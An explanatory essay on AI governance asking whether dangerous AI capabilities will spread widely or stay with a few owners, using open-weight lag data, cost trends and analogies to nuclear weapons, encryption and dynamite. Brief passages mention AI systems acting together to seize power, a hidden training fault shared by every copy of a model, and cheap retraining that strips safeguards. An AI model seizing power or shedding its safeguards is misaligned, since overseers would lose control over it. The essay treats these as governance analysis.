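# Will Dangerous AI Capabilities Spread to Everyone or Stay with a Few Owners?

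## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Advanced AI may make possible new weapons, new ways to influence people and new fortunes. Researchers disagree about whether these will spread to nearly everyone, as most software eventually does, or stay with a few companies, governments or individuals. This question belongs to AI governance, the field that studies how societies can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence.

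Two hypothetical scenarios mark the ends of the range. In the first, a model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus is available online as a free download. Nearly all of the millions of people who can get it would never use it that way, but one person who wants to is enough to cause a pandemic. Nobody can recall the file, and no authority has a list of who holds it.

Now suppose that one company or ruler has an AI far stronger than anyone else's. Nobody else can download it, so terrorists can't use it to make a virus. It plans, invents and makes money only for its owner. The courts, voters and rivals that normally restrain powerful people have nothing to match it. Researchers call it extreme power concentration when a very small group holds power that no one else can check.

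The obvious remedy for each scenario makes the other more likely. A government worried about the virus will want to restrict access to strong models, which leaves them with few owners, while a government worried about the ruler will want many people to have copies.

### Models, weights and compute

The AI models discussed here are very large files of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does well at its tasks. Both training and running a model take compute, meaning processing power, mostly from specialised chips. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, more than four times what the best AI chip of 2022 could hold in memory. So a person may be free to download a large model but lack the machines to run it. Smaller models need less hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source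 AI* (2026) reports that farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that fits on a phone and works without a signal.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it.

People can use a closed model only through its owner's service. The weights stay on the owner's computers, so the owner can log requests, block some of them, change the model or cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer has none of those powers over the copies and can't keep safeguards in place on them. The standard definition of open source AI is stricter than open-weight because it also requires information about the training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none provided the data information that the definition requires.

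*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) lists steps in between: downloads for approved applicants only, downloads with some components withheld, and access through a programming interface. At the far end are models that only a select group of developers may know exist.

As of 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring public model is Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. It scores 368 on the index of test results that Raschka (2026) uses to compare models over time in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 337, a level that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scores 323. These figures cover only public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with private ones. Far more people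 use AI models than develop them. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, has about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven worldwide, and more than 100 million paying subscribers, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

### Four things that "access" can mean

A person who can put questions to a model through a service has access to it, but someone who holds a copy of the weights has much stronger access. A person may also have a say in how the model behaves, or own part of the income it earns. Arguments about "wide access" often switch between these, even though a person can use ChatGPT without holding its weights, having a say in how it behaves, or owning any of the income it earns.

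Using it is close to universal, at least where the service operates. OpenAI funds a free version partly through advertising, as it describes in a statement titled *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, where "access" means use. The statement reports advertising income at a rate of $1 billion a year, so as more people use the free version, the owners have more to sell to advertisers.

None of those users receives the weights of the model they use. OpenAI has published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. TechRadar's August 2026 article *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* lists no others from OpenAI and none from Anthropic. Most major Chinese developers release weights.

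Users also don't decide how ChatGPT behaves, beyond the instructions they give it. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has final authority. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation's board had eight members under the structure announced in October 2025, and the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. The same page lists the owners of the business at that point as the Foundation with 26 per cent, Microsoft with roughly 27, and current and former employees and investors with the remaining 47.

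Income can benefit people other than its owner. The Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so its share of the income could in principle reach people who own nothing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it made about $41 million in grants that year. The grants equal about one dollar for every $4,000 of that value. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since shares are not cash and the restructuring was two months old at the time, but it shows that we can infer little from an owner's stated purpose about where the money goes in a given year.

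Deciding how a model behaves is the easiest of the four to overlook, because users mostly notice it when something goes wrong. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed some requests to an older, weaker model, including some about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, that the filter would sometimes catch harmless requests and was triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Customers had no part in setting the filter, though there may be excellent reasons for it.

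*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) discusses how Anthropic altered a model's behaviour without telling users, then reversed course after many researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the real problem was that the company's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make", rather than the bad decision itself. Governments can also intervene. Official directives had earlier led Anthropic to withdraw versions of its top models, as Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*.

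Whoever holds a copy of a model's weights usually gains the other powers too. With enough compute, they can run the model, retrain it to behave differently and keep whatever it earns. This is why open weights matter as much to people who fear concentrated power as to people who fear misuse. But the copy is of a particular model at a particular date. If the developer has since built a much stronger one, the holder of the old copy has real independence but may still be badly outmatched.

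Seger and colleagues drew similar distinctions within the slogan "democratising AI". They found people using it to mean wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits and wider participation in governance, meaning decisions about how AI is used, developed and shared. They mainly warn against treating all four as a matter of making AI more accessible. The goals can conflict, because a public with a real say in governance may choose to restrict some systems, which would make AI use and development less democratic.

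In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says that it wants to "empower people broadly" and does not want power to collect among a few companies, governments or individuals. The company has gone a long way towards this if empowering people means letting them use AI, but not if it means letting them hold the strongest model or decide what that model will do. The second scenario above could therefore occur even if every phone had a cheap and useful assistant.

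### Concentration of what?

The four meanings concern what a given person has. Describing a whole industry also requires saying what it is that only a few owners hold, and *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (Matthew Barnett, 2024) distinguishes three answers. Barnett was responding to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had proposed sorting possible futures by whether AI's rapid rise happens inside one organisation or across many organisations and countries. Barnett agreed that this mattered but thought the word "concentrated" was too vague.

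Barnett distinguishes three dimensions of AI concentration. The first is development, or how few organisations build the leading models, which could be measured by their share of compute, revenue or research breakthroughs. The second is service provision, or how few companies run models on their machines and offer them to customers. Development can be concentrated when service provision is not, because a single developer might license its model to hundreds of independent hosts. The third is control over use, or who directs AI systems and chooses their tasks. It can range from a single president commanding every major system to billions of people each using their own systems for their own ends.

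In October 2024, Barnett saw clear signs that development was concentrating and moderately strong evidence that service provision was consolidating, while control over use looked diffuse. One person can therefore call AI highly concentrated because a few firms build the best models, while another calls it highly decentralised because huge numbers of people decide what to do with it. Both are right, because they are measuring different things. The same picture largely holds in late 2026. In a 1 September ranking that Mozilla reproduces, the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so service provision is probably less concentrated just below the frontier than at it.

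Barnett says that the three dimensions can vary independently. This is true of them as descriptions, but it is more doubtful that their causes are independent. People who use a closed model control it only with the provider's permission. The provider chooses which tasks the service will accept, and can restrict them further or end access. If a billion people direct their own assistants this way, control is diffuse only as long as the provider, or a government with authority over the provider, allows it. Someone with a copy of the weights doesn't need the provider's permission, but does need the compute to run the model.

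This bears on Barnett's conclusion about AI systems escaping human control. A common fear is that the world's powerful AIs could act together as a single agent with its own goals and seize power. Barnett argues that this fear assumes concentrated control, and that it becomes less plausible when many people direct AI systems toward many different goals. His argument has some merit, but a billion users may all be directing copies of the same few models. If training has left a hidden fault in one of those models, every copy has it, whatever task its user gives it, so concentrated development could matter a good deal even when control is widely spread.

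### Benefits and dangers can spread separately

The good and harmful uses of a model can each spread widely or stay with a few people, which makes four combinations. Debates over open and closed models often consider only the two in which benefits and dangers both reach everyone or both stay with a few. The number of people that counts as widespread also differs greatly between good and harmful uses. Reaching only ten thousand people would be a poor result for public health if the model gave medical advice, but far too many if it gave them the means to start a pandemic.

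Both can spread widely. Google researchers published a technique for imitating styles in computer-generated pictures but withheld the code, citing the risk that malicious people would use such pictures to mislead viewers. Within eleven days, according to Seger and colleagues, one person had reproduced the technique to run on Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable image generator, and released the result to everyone, so artists and forgers got it on the same day.

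The dangers can also spread while the benefits stay narrow. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Access to it would mainly help pharmaceutical researchers, a fairly small group, but others could easily repurpose it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. Putting such a tool on the open internet would add little benefit and a great deal of risk.

The same tool can also give the reverse combination. If a designated laboratory runs it under controls and the resulting medicines go to anyone who needs them, the benefits are wide and the dangerous use is narrow, although almost nobody has access to the model in any of the four senses. Anthropic is attempting something similar with a general-purpose model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model. Fable has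 strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations with a beneficial purpose in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which lacks those safeguards.

Finally, both can stay with a few. The first general release of this pair, in June 2026, is an example if we consider only its cybersecurity ability. Anthropic lifted some safeguards only for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, working with the US government, on the grounds that people could otherwise misuse the model to cause serious damage. Neither a small firm trying to find holes in its own software nor a criminal looking for holes in other people's could get the same help. Customers of the chosen organisations presumably gained some protection indirectly, so the benefits reached more people than the access did.

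Safeguards and vetting can separate good uses of a model from harmful ones only while its weights stay with the developer and the people it has approved. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to academics and others case by case to prevent misuse. A week later somebody leaked them, and anyone could then download the model. Even without a leak, the separation fails if another developer releases an open-weight model that is as good at the dangerous task.

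## Why some earlier weapons stayed rare and others spread

Approval lists and safeguards stop working once somebody else can make the same thing, so their usefulness depends heavily on how hard it is to make. In October 1945, about ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that newspapers printed diagrams of protons and neutrons but hardly discussed how difficult the bomb was to manufacture. He argued that dominant weapons that are expensive or hard to make tend to lead to despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance.

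Only industrial states could build tanks, battleships and bombers, but almost any country could make muskets, which Orwell thought had made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. A simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", he wrote, as long as nothing can counter it.

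Orwell gathered from President Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could afford the industrial effort needed to build the atomic bomb. He expected two or three super-states to acquire it, tacitly agree never to use it on one another, and dominate everyone else indefinitely. If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, he thought, it might have brought back barbarism or ended the centralised police state.

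Orwell's forecast was about half right. No nuclear power has used the bomb on another, and the United States and Russia still hold almost 86 per cent of all warheads. But he also expected the outlook for subject peoples to become even more hopeless, and most of Europe's colonies in Asia and Africa became independent within thirty years. Algeria won its independence from France in 1962, two years after France tested its first bomb. Nuclear weapons are not much use for governing people, so the price of a weapon doesn't determine who gains power from it.

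### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb stayed rare because the material for it was hard to produce, not because the physics was secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that physicists all over the world knew about chain reactions, critical mass and the basic ideas of enrichment well before Hiroshima. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which can't sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium enriched in the much rarer uranium-235.

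The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, spent about $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945. Wellerstein calculates that about 80 per cent of this went on plants for making the material, and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. He thinks this explains why Germany never came close to building one. German scientists were not far behind in their understanding, but they never approached industrial production. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the average cost of the first four devices at $5 billion each, in 1996 prices. Further bombs would have cost much less, because most of the money had gone on plants that could keep producing.

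The large plants needed to make nuclear weapons are also hard to hide. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that other governments can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders. Inspectors also know to look for uranium being enriched to bomb grade and plutonium being extracted from spent fuel, since a power station can run without either.

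Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2024 the IAEA applied its safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states held a total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

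This impressive record has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and inspections work only where a government lets the inspectors in. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites by Israel and the United States began that day, and Iran still hasn't let them see the plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026, or whether it contained nuclear material. Modern centrifuge plants are much smaller than the wartime American enrichment plants, so inspections have probably become a weaker safeguard over time.

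Nuclear diplomacy is in trouble too. In 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, which Iran refused to accept. So far the number of nuclear states has not risen as a result, and a government that wants the bomb still has to get the fissile material, whatever diplomats agree on.

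### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government controlled its export under the same law as arms, so this section includes it among weapons.

For most of the twentieth century, good encryption was slow or expensive. Clerks did it by hand in 1900, and later field devices used gears. Electronics then cut the cost enormously. A scientific calculator that sold for under $100 in the late 1970s would have cost around a million dollars in 1945 and filled a room. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, observed that cheap digital hardware had made high-grade encryption affordable for commercial uses such as cash dispensers.

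Diffie and Hellman also took on a problem that cheap hardware did not solve. Two people who wanted to write to each other secretly first had to share a key, perhaps by courier. Each pair needed its own key, so a network of *n* people would need (*n*² − *n*)/2 keys, or 499,500 for 1,000 people. Diffie and Hellman proposed giving each person two keys, one for scrambling messages and one for unscrambling them, chosen so that nobody could feasibly work out the second from the first. Each user could then publish the scrambling key in a directory and keep the other secret. Strangers could write to each other privately without first sharing a key, and 1,000 people would need only 1,000 directory entries.

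Diffie and Hellman published the idea. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes their paper as a challenge to the government's domestic monopoly on ciphers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and eavesdropping agency, tried to slow such research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Hellman and other Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application.

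During the 1990s the US government kept export controls on encryption software and proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters showed how hard the software was to control by wearing T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption program, and foreign companies were writing their own programs. Court rulings and executive decisions gradually undid the controls. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the new export rules of 14 January 2000 as a victory in the eyes of the industry. The government did not reverse this policy after the attacks of September 2001, according to the same researchers' *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

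The failure of these export controls turned out well for most people, since online banking and shopping depend on encryption. The history of encryption is good evidence that export controls fail on cheap software. But encryption mainly protects its users, so its history is much weaker evidence that such a failure would be harmless if the software helped people attack one another.

### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and it soon became common in mining and construction. It was also a cheap and simple weapon, so by Orwell's rule it should have weakened the state. But in 1883, London's police set up a special branch to deal with Irish republicans who were bombing the city. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan mention that dynamite terrorism also spurred the growth of FBI surveillance. They say this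 only in passing, and fear of communism surely contributed too, but these changes strengthened the state, which is the opposite of what Orwell would have predicted.

The important difference between dynamite and muskets may be how many people it takes to use them effectively. Beating an army with muskets took thousands of people, and a cause that thousands will fight for usually has some popular support. One person with dynamite could kill a crowd without anyone's support, but could not replace the government. Officials couldn't keep dynamite away from everyone who might misuse it, so they watched people instead, and frightened citizens had a reason to let them.

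### Six tests for any capability

These histories suggest several things to check when estimating how far a capability will spread and who will gain from it. If a weapon needs a rare physical input, governments can withhold that input, and if production is detectable, they can tell when someone has got around the restriction. A fast fall in cost undermines both controls, because each year more people can afford what only a few could before. Ease of copying matters separately from cost, because someone who steals a program can give copies to everyone, which a bomb thief can't do. Skill acquired through practice can keep a weapon rare even after the instructions are public, and a lack of such skill has hampered several attempts at biological terrorism.

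The last test is whether a technology's effect depends on scale or reach. The number of holders matters most if a single copy can do the damage. If the effect grows with the number of machines, soldiers or listeners its owner has, a large owner can remain far stronger than a small one with the same technology.

| Test | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Dynamite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None once computers are common | None |
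| Detectable production | Usually, though small plants are harder to find | No | Factories yes, small stocks no |
| Fall in cost | Slow | Very fast | Cheap from early on |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | Almost free | Each stick needs new material |
| Hands-on skill | A great deal | Little for the user | Some |
| Scale or reach | One bomb can destroy a city, but deterrence needs a way to deliver it | Two people are enough | One person can kill many but not take power |

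For AI, the answers depend on whether someone is building a frontier model or using a finished one. Building a frontier model takes a lot of skill and a large number of advanced chips, which are a rare physical input. Other governments can probably detect a data centre big enough to build one from its size and electricity use, but they can't easily tell what the model is for. Klyman and Piliero note that no particular ability separates a peaceful model from a harmful one, so inspectors have no equivalent of bomb-grade uranium to look for.

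A finished model is much more like encryption software. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly, and nothing visible crosses a border. LLaMA's weights leaked within a week of its release. Further training can also remove a model's safeguards at little cost. Chips still limit who can run a very large model, but one person asking for advice needs far fewer of them than a company training a new model. The cost of matching earlier models also falls fast. Kapoor and Narayanan say rivals, especially states, can match the most capable models within months.

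The test of scale or reach gives different answers for different uses of AI. One copy may be enough to help someone write a malicious program, but doing the work of a million researchers takes far more chips, which only a few organisations could pay for. AI could therefore resemble both the cheap and the expensive weapons Orwell contrasted, with the same model spreading widely as a source of advice while a few owners keep most of the benefit of using it as a workforce.

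The tests also apply to whatever the model helps someone make, which can have a bottleneck of its own. If a freely downloadable model could do everything the designers at Los Alamos did, its users would still have no enriched uranium. The model would replace only the work that took 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. A model that also improved enrichment would be more worrying.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

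Several AI company heads, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the defence researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison for three reasons.

They first argue that AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important military use and supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy. This seems right, but it mainly shows that restricting AI would take useful tools away from many more people, not that the restrictions would fail.

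Horowitz and Kahn's objection about physical inputs is more damaging. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. They say AI has no such input. Chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can get more out of each chip. On this view, export controls give the country imposing them some time before others catch up.

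Klyman and Piliero had already given the best reply, which is that an advanced model, like a bomb, needs finite physical inputs. In 2024 the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the necessary compute, so governments could limit who builds the most capable models. Klyman and Piliero draw only a limited conclusion from this, because they also think that stopping a model from spreading is next to impossible once someone has built and released it. The two pairs of researchers agree that released models are very hard to contain, and they disagree mostly about how much controlling chips would help.

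So far chips look like a partial bottleneck. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed one, which leaves little time to prepare, whereas the difficulty of getting enriched uranium has kept most countries from building nuclear weapons for decades. But uranium controls never worked perfectly either. Even a few months could help a government that used them to fix vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines.

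Finally, Horowitz and Kahn argue that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that a future superintelligence might be an exception. This describes most commercial and military uses well, since a country with last year's model is somewhat worse off than one with this year's. It fits less well for a fixed capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Once a model can do that reliably, a terrorist has little need for a better one, and an old copy on a hard drive stays dangerous until people have a defence against the pathogen.

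## How a capability gets cheaper while the frontier moves on

An old copy of a model keeps any dangerous abilities it has, while its holder falls further behind the leading companies. Both happen because the same amount of money buys a better model each year.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turn this trend into a simple model. A developer spends *i* dollars on compute for training. Hardware converts the dollars into a number of computing operations, *H*(*i*), and algorithms convert those operations into a level of performance, *p*, such as accuracy on a test. Together the two steps give

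*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)) = *C*(*i*)

where *C* stands for compute efficiency, the rate at which money becomes performance. Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same *i* gives a higher *p* at a later date.

Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022, the number of operations needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months because of better algorithms. Together, these rates would cut the cost of a given result about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. The cost of training a model to 93 per cent accuracy on one standard image test actually fell slightly more than that, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

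Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people and organisations can reach it. The performance effect is that developers can achieve higher performance on the same budget, which helps the largest developers as well as the smallest.

They illustrate this with three developers of different sizes and an unspecified "Capability X". To add invented numbers to their example, suppose efficiency improves tenfold a year and the developers' training budgets stay fixed at $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000.

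| Year | Cost of training a model with Capability X | Who can afford it | What the $1 billion budget would have cost to match in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | The largest developer | $1 billion |
| 2 | $10 million | The middle developer too | $100 billion |
| 4 | $100,000 | All three | $10 trillion |

The smallest developer gets Capability X after four years but has not caught up at all, because the largest has moved on to models that nobody could have afforded at the start. In this example the lag between any two developers stays the same. It equals the time that efficiency takes to improve by the ratio of their budgets:

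lag in years = log(ratio of budgets) ÷ log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

If the richest developer can spend a hundred times as much as a smaller one, and the cost of reaching a given capability falls tenfold each year, the smaller developer can afford that capability two years later. A capability can therefore spread to everyone while the richest developer stays two years ahead.

The lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more compute can't do noticeably better at it. But a slight edge can matter a great deal in contests, such as the examples Pilz and colleagues mention of share trading, lawsuits and competition for an audience's attention.

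They expect the largest developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first, for the same reason they encounter most useful ones first. Some specialised models may be exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3, so a small developer could conceivably be the first to build a dangerous specialised model.

### Which dangers depend on the frontier

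The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at a fixed capability from policies aimed at the frontier. A model needs a certain level of ability to help a novice hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Reaching that level may be extremely expensive for the first company to do it, but the cost then falls quickly. A rule that covers only the most capable models of the day will soon miss cheaper ones that can do the same thing.

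To explain the difficulty, Toner imagines that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, at a lower level of enrichment. Inspectors could start by watching a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would get more intrusive and less effective. Toner thinks AI is similar because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

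Other dangers depend on having a more capable model than others do. A ruler who wants to overpower rivals gains much less from a model that the rivals also have, so extreme power concentration is mainly a danger from frontier models. Policies aimed at the frontier are also easier to enforce. Toner thinks export controls can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but that it is much more realistic to use them to limit how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands.

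Toner also leaves out of her argument the risk that AI systems escape human control. People have never lived with machines more capable than themselves, though they have long adapted to criminals having dangerous tools.

Some people object that the frontier matters even for fixed capabilities, because defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. How well it works probably depends on the danger. A better model can find a flaw in a program before a weaker one does, and the program's owner can then fix it. But as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

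### How fast the price falls

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year (Emberson and Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). If that continued, a task that costs $10,000 now would cost about $770 after one year, $59 after two and under $5 after three.

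This is the cost of using a model, not of training one. A terrorist with $5 could use the model in the example only if somebody else had already trained it and the terrorist could get access to it.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Both models are closed, so OpenAI could still refuse to answer a question, however low the price. The capability leaves its owner's control only when an open-weight model has it too.

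The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues from the same figures, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies' own models are getting smarter and also cheaper at any given level of capability. This is the performance effect again, applied to running models instead of training them.

The 13-fold figure is an average across scores that AI reached at different times. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when AI first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If AI had only just become able to do the $10,000 task, the task would probably get cheaper faster than in the example at first, and more slowly later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors match it. If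 so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins, which doesn't lower costs for someone running a downloaded model on their own chips.

Estimates of how fast prices fall also vary a lot with the test and the method. Epoch AI earlier found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in the price of a given level of ability at 5-fold to 10-fold a year, but finds that running the newest models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

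When a danger depends on a fixed level of capability, the hardware a model needs may matter more than its price per question, because someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with a provider and can't be cut off. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

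Epoch AI has measured the general lag twice, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch counted the time between the first closed model to reach each level on the index and the first open-weight one. The average since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The lag varied widely. An open-weight model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model.

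In May 2026, Epoch AI used a different method and found that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch had instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would have been six months.

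The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the methods differ and four months is well within the earlier estimate's margin of error. A study of 17 tests gives somewhat better evidence. Ihle (2026) separated public tests, whose questions anyone can look up, from private ones, and recorded when closed and open-weight models first passed each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart. Open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. The lag was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since on both kinds of test.

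A likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train more on material resembling the public tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on tests than American developers of closed models do, because they want to appear close behind. It also says that the Chinese developers' models are strong, and that it would be naive to attribute their results to test preparation alone.

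The private figures may be somewhat too high. People who run private tests don't want the questions to leak, so they often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. Some of the tests are also not completely private. OpenAI had access to one of them, which could make closed models look better than they are.

The kind of task also matters. On Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). The lag in hacking ability is similar, at six to seven months in October 2026 (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

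Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and calculated that closed models could therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures AI models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. This calculation assumes that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If progress were faster, the same lag would mean a bigger difference in ability, which is one reason a short lead might become very valuable.

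Unreleased models make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a company uses a new model privately for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release. The published lag is four months, but the company had the capability for seven months before anyone could download it. Epoch accepts that its estimates may be too low because leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

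The published figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open-weight ones, not how long open-weight models will take to catch up with today's closed ones. If the gap is growing, catching up will take longer than the published lag. But people preparing defences against a particular danger would be unwise to count on having eight or ten months, because a single open-weight model that is unusually good at the dangerous task could arrive sooner.

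### How a capability gets out

The simple model assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves. In practice there are quicker ways to get a capability, and they differ in how many people end up with it.

Open release spreads a capability to the most people. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. A month later, the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that K3 and GLM 5.3, from another Chinese developer, could do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that customers were paying closed-model companies for. Such a release spares everyone else the cost of training. If a model with Capability X were released this way, the small developer in the table would not have to wait four years until it could afford to train its own. It would need only enough chips to run the released model.

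Distillation takes more work but doesn't require the owner's consent. A developer sends large numbers of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This can copy much of the strong model's ability without the cost of the original research. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent it, because the copier never needs to see them. The owner can try to spot suspicious customers, limit how much they ask or hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, but answers that are useful to customers can also be used for training.

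Distillation also has limits, because the copier needs a reasonably capable model to start with and can't query a model that its owner keeps private. Distillation therefore tends to shorten the time between a model's public release and when open-weight rivals appear, but does little to shorten the private period before release. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the catch-up comes from distillation.

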